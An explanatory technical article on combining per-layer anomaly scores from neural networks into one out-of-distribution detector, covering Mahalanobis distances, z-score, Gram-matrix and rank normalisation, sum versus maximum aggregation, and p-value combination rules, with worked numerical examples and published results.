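# Combining anomaly scores from several network layers into one detector

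## What a multi-layer detector does and why one layer may not be enough

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing when a machine-learning model receives an input unlike its training data. A classifier trained to sort pictures into ten kinds of object can only answer with one of those ten, so it will misclassify a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute this problem to the closed-set assumption in ordinary training, which is that every later input will come from the same distribution as the training data. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags inputs that break this assumption, so that a person can review them or the system can decline to answer.

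Researchers call data of the kind the network trained on *in-distribution*, and an input from any other distribution an *outlier*, or out-of-distribution input. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) complain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most detectors work from the very end of the network. A multi-layer detector measures how unusual the input looks at several layers and combines those measurements into one decision.

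### Scoring an input at one layer

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called its *activations*, from the numbers the previous layer produced. In a convolutional network, a standard design for images, the activations form a stack of grids called *channels*. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image.

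The usual way to turn activations into a score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They first average each grid to a single number. A layer with 64 channels then turns any picture into a list of 64 numbers, which loses the information about where in the picture each pattern occurred. $f_\ell(x)$ denotes this list for input $x$ and layer $\ell$.

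The next job is to describe what ordinary activations look like. For each class $c$, average the lists of all $N_c$ training inputs of that class. This gives the class mean:

$$\mu_{\ell,c} = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f_\ell(x_i)$$

Then measure how the $N$ training inputs scatter around their own class means. Lee and colleagues pool all classes into one shared covariance matrix, which holds the spread of every channel and the correlation between every pair of channels:

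$$\Sigma_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \left(f_\ell(x_i)-\mu_{\ell,c}\right)\left(f_\ell(x_i)-\mu_{\ell,c}\right)^\top$$

The layer score of a new input is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M_\ell(x) = \min_c \left(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\right)^\top \Sigma_\ell^{-1} \left(f_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\right)$$

Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front so that familiar inputs get high confidence. Without it, a larger value means a more unusual input. The formula has no square root, so it gives the squared distance, though papers often just call it the distance.

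The inverse covariance $\Sigma_\ell^{-1}$ makes the Mahalanobis distance differ from straight-line distance. Suppose two channels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An input that lies 1 above the mean on both channels has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. An input that lies 1 above the mean on the first and 1 below on the second is just as far away in a straight line, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 20, because ordinary inputs almost never differ from the mean in this way. Lee and colleagues compared the two distances on a ResNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, using TinyImageNet pictures as outliers. The Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups of pictures better than either the straight-line distance or the classifier's top probability.

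The method assumes that the activations within each class form a Gaussian cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues support this by showing algebraically that a classifier built from such clouds computes class probabilities of the same form as the last step of a standard network. This makes the assumption plausible for the features just before the output, though it doesn't prove it, and it gives no particular reason to expect Gaussian clouds in the early layers. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise the same doubt about hidden layers in general. A distance can still rank inputs usefully when the activations aren't Gaussian, but it should not be read as a probability.

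Distances from different layers also differ in scale. If each training input is measured from its own class mean, the average squared distance is exactly the number of channels, so ordinary inputs score around 512 in a layer with 512 channels and around 64 in a layer with 64. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes work on chest X-rays that divides each layer's score by its channel count, since the deep layers would otherwise dominate any sum.

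### From a score to a decision

The detector flags every input that scores above a threshold. To choose the threshold, developers set aside *calibration data*, in-distribution examples that they keep out of the network's training. If they sort 1,000 calibration pictures from lowest to highest score, a threshold just above the 950th score flags the top 50, or 5%. A threshold set on the training pictures would be too low, because the class means and covariance came from those pictures, which therefore tend to lie closer to the means than new ordinary pictures do.

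A detector's *false alarm rate* is the share of in-distribution inputs it flags. Its *detection rate at 5% false alarms* is the share of outliers it flags when the threshold is set to give a 5% false alarm rate. *FPR95* is the share of outliers it misses at that threshold, so it equals 100% minus the detection rate.

*AUROC* doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, so 50% means the score is useless and 100% means it separates the two groups completely. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold used in practice. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, a detector that uses the network's output probabilities, on a network for CIFAR-10. With street-view house numbers as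 the outliers, ODIN had an AUROC of 89.9% but missed 50.9% of the house numbers at a 5% false alarm rate.

Detection is a yes-or-no test, and papers disagree about which answer counts as "positive". Lee and colleagues call an in-distribution input positive, so their "TNR at 95% TPR" is the detection rate at 5% false alarms. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) calls the outlier positive, which gives the same abbreviation a different meaning.

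| "Positive" means | A true positive is | FPR95 is |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (Lee and colleagues, Karmacharya and colleagues) | an ordinary input that passes | the share of outliers missed when 95% of ordinary inputs pass |
| Outlier (Hendrycks and colleagues) | an outlier that the detector flags | the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers |

The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different results. Suppose that ordinary scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outlier scores follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. For the same detector and data, the first definition gives an FPR95 of 43% and the second gives 90%. The AUROC is 81% either way. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that never mention which definition they use, and *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*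 (2023) makes the same complaint about papers that cite one another while switching between the two.

The first definition has a practical advantage because its threshold depends only on ordinary data, which are all a developer can count on having. Under the second, the threshold changes with each new set of outliers, and a detector in use cannot make that adjustment.

### The evidence that layers differ

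Lee and colleagues found early evidence that the last layer doesn't always give the best anomaly score, which is a reason to combine layers. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network whose layers are grouped into blocks, on CIFAR-10. They then computed the Mahalanobis score at each block and plotted the AUROC that each block achieved by itself. The outliers were images from TinyImageNet, indoor and outdoor scenes from LSUN, house numbers from SVHN, and images that the DeepFool attack had altered slightly to fool the classifier. For TinyImageNet, LSUN and DeepFool, scores from low blocks often beat the score from the final features. The overall trends on a ResNet were similar.

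This result has two limitations. First, Lee and colleagues shrank the TinyImageNet and LSUN images to 32 by 32 pixels to match CIFAR-10. Shrinking may leave traces that early layers are well suited to detect, so part of the low blocks' advantage could come from how the test sets were prepared. Second, a plot like this can identify the best block only if the outliers are already available.

Chest X-rays give a case closer to real use. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, computed a Mahalanobis score after every operation inside an 18-layer ResNet, using a separate covariance matrix for each class where Lee and colleagues share one. When they pasted grey squares onto the scans, earlier layers detected them best, while white rings were detected best at a different depth. They then trained networks to recognise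 fluid around the lungs, using only scans without any medical devices, and tested them on patients with pacemakers. The score at the last hidden layer, where most papers measure, had an AUROC of 57.1%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The score at the best point in the network had an AUROC of 75.1%. With a network trained on men's scans and tested on women's, the figures were 55.6% and 72.2%, and the best point was at a different place in the network. Anthony and Kamnitsas label the higher figures as coming from an oracle, because they found the best point by looking at the outliers. Those figures are therefore upper limits for a single layer, since nobody would know in advance where to measure.

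Outliers caused by *covariate shift*, a change in appearance such as blur, style or a different sensor while the classes stay the same, tend to show up in early layers. Those caused by *semantic shift*, a change in content such as a class the network was never taught, tend to show up in late layers. Guglielmo and Masana found this pattern on an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, using a different layer score called energy.

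This pattern is only a tendency, and Karmacharya and colleagues found exceptions in both directions. In their vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, photographs of textures, which count as new content, stood out better in earlier layers, while artistic renditions of familiar classes stood out best at the final layer. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found in *Mysteries of the Deep* that the last layer was still the best single choice in most of the pretrained vision models they tested, so the pattern is not a reason to use a middle layer alone.

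### Four steps, and an example in three layers

In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) divide the construction of a multi-layer detector into four steps and show that several earlier methods can be described by the same steps.

1. *Score each layer.* Compute one number per layer for the input. The Mahalanobis distance is one option. Raghuram and colleagues ask only that larger values mean a larger departure from ordinary inputs.
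2. *Normalise.* Transform the scores so that a given value means roughly the same thing at every layer.
3. *Aggregate.* Merge the normalised scores into one, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest.
4. *Threshold.* Flag the input if the merged score is too high, with the cut-off set on ordinary data to give a chosen false alarm rate.

Their full version scores the input against the class the network predicted and then against every possible true class, and it can also treat layers in pairs. A detector can merge or skip steps. One that models all the layer scores together needs no separate aggregation. Lee and colleagues skip the second step because they add up raw distances with weights fitted on examples, and the weights account for the differences in size.

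In this example with invented numbers, a network has an early, a middle and a last layer. The first two rows below describe the Mahalanobis distances of ordinary inputs at each layer. Input A is a blurred picture of a class the network was trained on, input B is a sharp picture of a class it was not trained on, and input C is an ordinary picture.

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
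| In-distribution mean | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| In-distribution standard deviation | 40 | 15 | 10 |
| Input A (blurred, known class) | 320 | 118 | 52 |
| Input B (unseen class) | 208 | 112 | 78 |
| Input C (ordinary) | 220 | 91 | 54 |

In real convolutional networks, the deep layers usually have the most channels and so the largest distances. Here the order is reversed, which doesn't affect the arithmetic.

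Suppose ordinary distances follow a bell curve at each layer. The threshold that gives 5% false alarms is then about 266 for the early layer, 125 for the middle one and 66 for the last. The early layer detects A but not B, and the last layer detects B but not A. A's score at the last layer is 52, lower than that of the ordinary picture C. The middle layer detects neither A nor B, although both score above its average.

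An obvious fix is to run all three detectors and flag an input if any one of them does. This catches A and B and lets C through, but it raises more false alarms. Each detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs, so together they could wrongly flag up to 15% if their errors never overlapped, or about 14% if their errors were independent. Bringing the combined rate back to 5% requires higher thresholds, and how much higher depends on how the three scores vary together on ordinary data.

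## Putting the layer scores on one scale, then adding them or taking the largest

Adding the layer scores would replace three thresholds with one, but a plain sum fails when the layers differ in scale, as the three-layer example shows.

### Why raw scores cannot be added

Ordinary inputs in the example have average distances of 200, 100 and 50, so their sums average 350. If the three distances vary independently, the variance of the sum is 1,925, with 1,600 (40 squared) from the early layer, 225 from the middle layer and 100 from the last. The early layer contributes 83% of the variance. The sum has a standard deviation of about 44, and a threshold of about 422 gives 5% false alarms.

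Input A, the blurred picture, has a sum of 490, so the detector flags it. Input B, the picture of an unseen class, has a sum of 398 and passes. B's last-layer score is 28 above average, which is nearly three standard deviations for that layer. But 28 is less than one standard deviation of the early-layer scores, so B's sum is well within the range that early-layer variation alone produces in ordinary inputs.

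*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) notes that, in general, larger scores can overwhelm smaller ones whether or not they are more informative. Choi, Yoon and colleagues go further in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), writing that simple adding "should be prohibited".

The usual remedy is to subtract each layer's ordinary mean and divide by its ordinary standard deviation. The result is a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations above average:

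$$z_\ell(x) = \frac{s_\ell(x) - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

Here $s_\ell(x)$ is the score of input $x$ at layer $\ell$, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of ordinary scores at that layer. For the three inputs this gives:

| | Early | Middle | Last | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A (blurred, known class) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Input B (unseen class) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
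| Input C (ordinary) | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Threshold for 5% false alarms | | | | 2.85 | 2.12 |

Both the sum and the maximum now flag A and B and let C through. The thresholds are calculated for independent, bell-shaped scores. Real layer scores are usually correlated, which changes the thresholds, so developers should set them using calibration data.

### What z-scores assume

Z-scores are common in recent detectors. *SALAD* (2025), a detector for faulty objects in photographs, has three branches that detect different kinds of fault. It turns each branch's output into a z-score, using means and standard deviations from a validation set, and adds the three z-scores.

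Comparing z-scores across layers assumes that a z-score of 3 is equally unusual at every layer. That is true only if ordinary scores have the same shape of distribution at every layer, and converting them to z-scores doesn't change that shape. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which tests detectors on battery data, warns that z-scores may therefore work poorly when the data aren't Gaussian.

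Suppose the last layer's scores on ordinary inputs follow an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, while the other two layers' scores stay bell-shaped. About 1.8% of ordinary inputs would score above 3 at the last layer, compared with 0.13% under a bell curve. The maximum rule would need a threshold of 2.39 instead of 2.12 to keep false alarms at 5%, and the last layer would cause about two thirds of them. The higher threshold would make the detector less sensitive at the other two layers.

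Extreme calibration scores also inflate the standard deviation. A robust z-score avoids this by replacing the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation. This helps if the extremes are mistakes, such as corrupted pictures in the calibration set. If the layer naturally produces extreme scores on ordinary inputs, the smaller estimated spread gives those inputs even larger z-scores, and the layer causes more of the false alarms.

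### Dividing by the expected deviation: the Gram-matrix detector

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2020) uses a different scale. Its detector measures how strongly pairs of channels activate together and compares the result with the range seen in training.

A layer with $n_\ell$ channels and $p_\ell$ positions per channel gives a matrix of activations $F_\ell$ with $n_\ell$ rows and $p_\ell$ columns. Its *Gram matrix* is $F_\ell F_\ell^\top$. Each entry is the sum, over all positions, of the product of two channels' activations, so it is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. Sastry and Oore also compute higher-order versions by raising each activation to a power $p$ before forming the Gram matrix, then taking the $p$-th root of each entry. This gives more weight to the strongest activations. They use every power from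 1 to 10.

The detector then works as follows.

1. For each class, record the smallest and largest value of every Gram entry over the training pictures that the network assigns to that class.
2. For a new input, look up the ranges for its predicted class. An entry inside its range contributes nothing. An entry outside contributes its relative distance from the nearer limit. With a range of 2 to 10, a value of 7 contributes 0, a value of 13 contributes 0.3, and a value of 1 contributes 0.5.
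3. Add up these contributions over all entries and powers to get the layer's deviation $\delta_\ell$.
4. Divide each layer's deviation by its average on held-out ordinary pictures, then add the layers:

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_\ell \frac{\delta_\ell(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{val}}[\delta_\ell]}$$

The held-out pictures are a random tenth of the in-distribution pictures that the network didn't train on. Sastry and Oore repeated each experiment ten times, choosing a new random tenth each time. In practice they used row sums of the Gram matrices instead of single entries, which saved computation and changed the results by less than 0.5%.

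The Gram detector was tested on ResNets and DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and on house numbers. Across 32 pairings of a trained network with a set of far outliers (ones plainly unlike the training data), it had the highest detection rate at 5% false alarms in 22, tied in 7 and came second in 3. One of its rivals, the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, had the advantage of layer weights tuned on a sample of the same outliers it was tested on. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Gram detector caught 97.6% of house numbers and the Mahalanobis detector caught 87.8%. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Gram detector caught 80.8% and the Mahalanobis detector caught 91.9%.

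The Gram detector did badly on near outliers, which closely resemble the training data. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it caught 32.9% of CIFAR-100 images, about the same as the 33.3% caught using the classifier's top probability. On a DenseNet, it caught 26.7%, against 40.3% for the top probability.

Some of the good results on far outliers may also come from how the test pictures were made. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Gram detector caught 97.2% of shrunken LSUN scenes but only 65.5% of cropped ones. The top probability caught more of the cropped scenes (28.6%) than the shrunken ones (17.6%), so the cropped pictures weren't harder for every method. This fits the suspicion that shrinking leaves traces that layer-based detectors pick up.

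An earlier version of the paper, Sastry and Oore's *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019), compared the same detector with and without the division in step 4. Leaving out the near-outlier pairs, the average detection rate was 95.7% with the division and 90.4% without. Most of the gain came from particular cases. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with LSUN outliers, dividing raised the rate from 62.4% to 97.0%, but for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 with iSUN outliers, the rate rose only from 95.3% to 95.9%. In a few cases the raw sum was better. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it caught 42.2% of CIFAR-100 pictures, against 32.8% after scaling. A raw sum in effect weights the layers by the scale of their scores, which sometimes happens to favour the right layer.

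Dividing each layer's score by its average makes layers comparable only if their spread is proportional to their average. This can be reasonable for Gram deviations, which start at zero and have no upper limit, but it is a poor fit for squared Mahalanobis distances. If activations are Gaussian, a layer with $d$ channels has an average squared distance of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. After division, an input three standard deviations above average exceeds the average by 0.53 at a layer with 64 channels but by only 0.19 at one with 512. Dividing by the average, or by the channel count as the chest X-ray work did, therefore gives wide layers too little influence.

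The range limits have a separate problem: they are the minimum and maximum over a training set, so they depend on its most extreme pictures, and more data can only widen the range. DEEL's software version of the detector, documented in *Gram method*, uses quantiles instead, which become more accurate with more data. DEEL reports that this improved results in its own experiments with a small network for handwritten digits and a ResNet for CIFAR-10.

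### Ranks against calibration data

A third option is to replace each layer score with its rank, the share of calibration inputs that score lower at that layer. If 970 of 1,000 calibration pictures score lower than the new input, its rank is 0.97. This requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, so heavy tails and skew don't matter. The calibration data only need to resemble the ordinary inputs the detector will receive. A high rank corresponds to a small p-value for that layer, and p-values can be combined with established rules.

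Adding plain ranks can miss an input that is extreme at only one layer, because a rank cannot exceed 1. Suppose an input is 10 standard deviations above average at the last layer and 0.2 above at the other two, which no ordinary input would be. Its ranks are about 0.58, 0.58 and 1.00, which add up to 2.16. The threshold for 5% false alarms is 2.33, so the sum of ranks misses the input. The sum of its z-scores is 10.4, which easily catches it. Taking the largest rank has a similar problem, because every input that exceeds all the calibration scores at any layer gets the same value.

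Some detectors mix the approaches. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) looks for mislabelled samples in farming data by averaging three versions of one anomaly score: a distance rescaled between two percentiles, a rank, and a robust z-score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. All three have an upper limit, so an extreme value in one cannot dominate the average. The drawback, as with plain ranks, is that a very extreme input scores hardly higher than an unusual one.

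### Class differences and small calibration sets

All of these scales can hide differences between classes. If ordinary cat pictures vary more than ordinary truck pictures, for example, a scale computed over both is too narrow for cats and too wide for trucks. The detector then raises too many false alarms on cats and misses outliers that the network labels as trucks. The Gram detector uses class-specific ranges but then divides by the same average deviation for every predicted class. Raghuram and colleagues describe both z-scores and division by an expected value as heuristic, and compute a separate p-value for each class instead.

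The predicted class can also be wrong, and it always is for an input from an unseen class. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) also scores an input by how far it falls outside class-specific limits, but it computes a score for every class and averages the scores, weighted by the network's class probabilities.

Separate scales for each class need much more data. With 1,000 calibration pictures and 10 classes, each class gets 100, and an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7% if the scores are bell-shaped. With 100 classes, each gets 10, and the typical error is about 24%. Ranks are affected more, because with 10 pictures the strongest possible result is that an input is more extreme than all 10, which happens by chance for one ordinary input in 11. An average can be estimated from fewer pictures than either, which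 favours the Gram detector's scale when data are short, unless a few extreme pictures dominate the average.

### The sum, the maximum and the positive parts

Once the scores are on one scale, the choice between adding them and taking the largest depends on how an outlier's deviation is spread over the layers. Adding works better when the outlier looks slightly odd at many layers, because the small deviations add up while the random variation partly cancels. If the outlier looks very odd at one layer and ordinary at the others, taking the largest works better.

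A sum has another weakness: scores below average count in an outlier's favour. An input that looks unusually typical at two layers can cancel out a clear warning from the third. Choi and colleagues avoid this by setting negative z-scores to zero before combining them:

$$S(x) = \left\| \max(z(x) + \beta,\ 0) \right\|_p$$

Here $z(x)$ is the list of layer z-scores, $\beta$ is an optional adjustment for each layer, and $p$ sets how strongly the largest values dominate. With $\beta = 0$ and $p = 1$, the formula gives the sum of the positive z-scores. With $\beta = 0$ and $p = 2$, it gives the square root of the sum of their squares, and as $p$ grows, the result approaches the largest positive z-score.

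Two more invented inputs show the difference between adding the scores and taking the largest. Input D is mildly unusual at every layer, and input E stands out only at the last layer. The thresholds again assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed.

| | z-scores | Sum (threshold 2.85) | Maximum (threshold 2.12) | Positive parts, $p = 2$ (threshold 2.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
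| Input D | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 5.4, flagged | 1.8, missed | 3.1, flagged |
| Input E | −0.8, −0.7, 2.5 | 1.0, missed | 2.5, flagged | 2.5, flagged |

The positive-parts rule catches both, but it misses an input with z-scores of 1.2 at every layer, which the sum catches, and an input with z-scores of 0, 0 and 2.2, which the maximum catches.

The difference in sensitivity between the sum and the maximum grows with the number of layers. With 100 independent layers, the sum flags an outlier that deviates at only one of them if its score there is at least 16.4 standard deviations above average, while the maximum flags it at 3.3. If the outlier deviates equally at all 100 layers, the sum flags it at 0.16 standard deviations per layer. Correlation between layers reduces this difference, because a deviation shared by many layers is then weaker evidence of an outlier.

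Developers who trust some layers more than others can weight the scores, a compromise between adding them equally and taking the largest. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) takes a weighted average of its layer scores, each of which measures how well the input matches typical examples.

### Two detectors that take the maximum

ROSE, a detector by Choi and colleagues, works on generative models, which learn to produce data like their training set and can estimate how probable a given picture is. These estimates are unreliable for finding outliers. A model trained on CIFAR-10 consistently rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 pictures, so using its estimate as a detector gave an AUROC of 8.1%, far below chance.

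ROSE measures instead how much a layer's parameters would need to change if the new input joined the training data. For each layer it computes the gradient $g_\ell(x)$, which gives the direction and strength of the change that would make the input more probable. It then compares this with the gradients of ordinary inputs:

$$s_\ell(x) = g_\ell(x)^\top \mathcal{F}_\ell^{-1}\, g_\ell(x)$$

The Fisher information matrix $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ is the average of $g_\ell g_\ell^\top$ over ordinary inputs. The formula has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance, with gradients in place of activations. Since $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ is far too large to invert directly, Choi and colleagues use an approximation. They turn the layer scores into z-scores and set $\beta = 0$ and $p = \infty$, so the final score is the largest positive z-score.

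On a variational autoencoder (a common type of generative model) trained on CIFAR-10, ROSE raised the AUROC for house numbers from 8.1% to 90.7%. On a mixture of outlier sets, it reached 91.8%. The closest competing method, likelihood regret, reached 91.3% but processed about 2.5 pictures per second, compared with about 110 for ROSE. On LSUN scenes, ROSE reached 52.6%, barely better than chance.

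Taking the maximum over more layers doesn't always improve detection, because each extra layer gives an ordinary input another chance to score high. Choi and colleagues also tested ROSE on GLOW, a different type of generative model, trained on pictures of clothing. Using all convolutional layers instead of one type of layer raised the AUROC for handwritten digits from 56.2% to 73.3%, but lowered it for house numbers from 95.1% to 83.5%.

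Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, attach a *one-class SVM* to each of several layers of a standard classifier. Each SVM learns a boundary around ordinary data and gives a positive score to points outside it. They choose the SVMs' settings using artificial outliers made from the training data, then adjust the network and the SVMs together. An input's final score is the highest score from any layer.

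They tested this on three network designs trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with five outlier sets: LSUN, TinyImageNet, house numbers, textures and plain colours. They shrank the outlier pictures with a better method than usual, because they found that the common one leaves artefacts that make outliers easy to spot. The detector had the best average AUROC in all six combinations of network and training set. On a 16-layer network for CIFAR-10, its average was 94.0%, compared with 91.7% for the next best method, which picks one layer using example outliers.

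In a separate comparison on the same network, with the five outlier sets mixed together, taking the largest layer score reached 93.7%, while the best single layer reached 91.6%. For CIFAR-100 the figures were 85.3% and 83.7%. The fifth layer was best for house numbers and the last was best for LSUN, and taking the maximum should help when the best layer differs between outlier sets. But the layer-adaptive detector again did poorly on LSUN. On the DenseNet for CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 84.4%, while the output-based ODIN had 94.0%.

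The layer-adaptive detector doesn't fully solve the scale problem. Wang and colleagues standardise the activations that go into each SVM, but not the scores that come out. The upper limit of the SVM score differs between layers, so an input that looks extremely unusual at a layer with a low limit can score lower there than at a layer with a high limit where it looks only mildly unusual. Converting the SVM scores to z-scores or ranks using calibration data would reduce this problem.

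Both sets of results compare whole detectors, so they don't isolate the effect of taking the maximum. Wang and colleagues do sum the layer scores, but to measure how much the layers disagree. On the CIFAR-10 network, the sum averaged 0.02 for house numbers, the outliers, and −0.16 for ordinary pictures. An average so near zero suggests that many layers gave the house numbers negative scores, which offset the positive ones.

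### Scales from the training data

ROSE takes its means and standard deviations from the model's training data. This carries the same risk as setting a threshold on that data. New ordinary inputs may score higher than the training inputs did, and the detector would then raise too many false alarms.

The size of the error can be calculated for Mahalanobis distances if activations are exactly Gaussian and each input's distance is measured from its own class mean. For a layer with 512 channels and a training set of 5,000 pictures in 10 equal classes, the average squared distance is exactly 512 for the training pictures and about 573 for fresh pictures from the same source. A threshold that flags 5% of the training pictures would flag about 60% of the fresh ones. With 50,000 training pictures, it would flag about 7%. These figures ignore any overfitting by the network itself, which would increase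 the error.

Resetting the threshold on fresh data corrects the false alarm rate but not the scales. When z-scores are computed from 5,000 training pictures, the average fresh picture scores about 2 standard deviations too high at a layer with 512 channels, but only 0.1 too high at a layer with 64. If the layer scores are added, this error raises the total by roughly the same amount for every ordinary input, and the new threshold corrects for it. If the largest score is used instead, the wide layer starts nearly 2 standard deviations above the narrow one, so the narrow layer has little effect on the result.

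The AUROC doesn't show whether the threshold is badly set, so a developer should also measure the false alarm rate on ordinary data that wasn't used for training or calibration.

*An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025), which combines several detectors for self-driving cars, also takes its means and standard deviations from training data. It first fits a smooth curve to the training scores to get more realistic values. Smoothing can reduce the influence of odd values, but it cannot correct for the difference between training and fresh data, because the training scores contain no information about that difference.

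Calibrating on data that the network didn't train on avoids the error. Raghuram and colleagues assume a labelled set of such data, made up of ordinary inputs. The Gram detector must use separate data because it divides by the average deviation at each layer. On the training set that average is zero at every layer, since every training picture lies inside ranges that the training pictures themselves defined.

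## Combining p-values across layers

The *layer p-value* of an input is the share of in-distribution inputs whose score at that layer is at least as large as its own, so a high rank means a small p-value. Statisticians have developed rules for combining several p-values into one since the early twentieth century.

### Estimating a layer p-value

Nobody knows the full distribution of in-distribution scores, so developers estimate the p-value from $n$ calibration inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

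$$p_\ell(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_\ell(x_i) \ge s_\ell(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

The symbol # means "the number of". If 29 of 1,000 calibration pictures score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is 30/1001, or about 0.03.

If an ordinary new input and the $n$ calibration inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, and no two scores tie, the new input is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. Its p-value is therefore uniform over $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \ldots, 1$. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the chance that an ordinary input gets a p-value of 0.05 or less is 50/1001, just under 5%.

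The ones added to the numerator and denominator of the empirical p-value count the new input as a member of its own comparison group. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) includes them because a p-value of zero leads to rejection at every threshold. Without them, a detector with 1,000 comparison inputs would give, on average, one ordinary input in 1,001 a p-value of zero.

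The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. The true rate for a particular set typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 inputs, and by about 2 with 100. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider a guarantee on the average too weak for safety-critical uses. They adjust the thresholds and prove a limit on false alarms that holds for the developer's actual calibration set.

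### Why flagging on any layer fails

Three layers at 5% each already push false alarms up to about 14% if their errors are independent, and the problem grows with depth. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, give the general formula. If each of $L$ independent layers wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of ordinary inputs, a detector that flags whenever any layer does has a false alarm rate of

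$$1 - (1-\alpha)^L$$

With 10 layers at 5% each, this is 40%. With 34 layers it is 83%.

The *Bonferroni correction*, the simplest fix, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of layers and flags the input if the result is at most 0.05. This keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% no matter how the layers depend on one another. But because it uses only the smallest p-value, it can miss inputs that look mildly odd at every layer, as the maximum rule does.

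### Five ways to merge the p-values

In the table, $L$ is the number of layers and $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(L)}$ are the p-values in increasing order. The third column gives the condition under which the standard threshold keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level.

| Rule | Formula | Condition | Kind of outlier it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | $F = -2\sum_\ell \ln p_\ell$ | Independent layers | Moderately odd at many layers |
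| Simes | $\min_k \frac{L}{k}\, p_{(k)}$ | Independent layers, or some kinds of positive dependence | Very odd at a few layers |
| Cauchy | $T = \frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell \tan\left((0.5 - p_\ell)\pi\right)$ | Independent layers; roughly right for small p-values under many kinds of dependence | Very odd at a few layers |
| Harmonic mean | $L \big/ \sum_\ell \frac{1}{p_\ell}$, times a correction factor | Any dependence, if the factor is large enough | Very odd at a few layers |
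| Twice the mean | $\frac{2}{L}\sum_\ell p_\ell$ | Any dependence | Odd at every layer |

Fisher's rule works because $-2\ln p$ follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom when $p$ is uniform. Adding $L$ independent copies gives a chi-square distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom. For three layers, 5% of ordinary inputs should have a sum above 12.6.

Simes' rule is a less strict Bonferroni correction. Like Bonferroni, it multiplies the smallest p-value by $L$, but it also multiplies the second smallest by $L/2$, the third smallest by $L/3$, and so on. The lowest result is the combined p-value, which is never larger than Bonferroni's.

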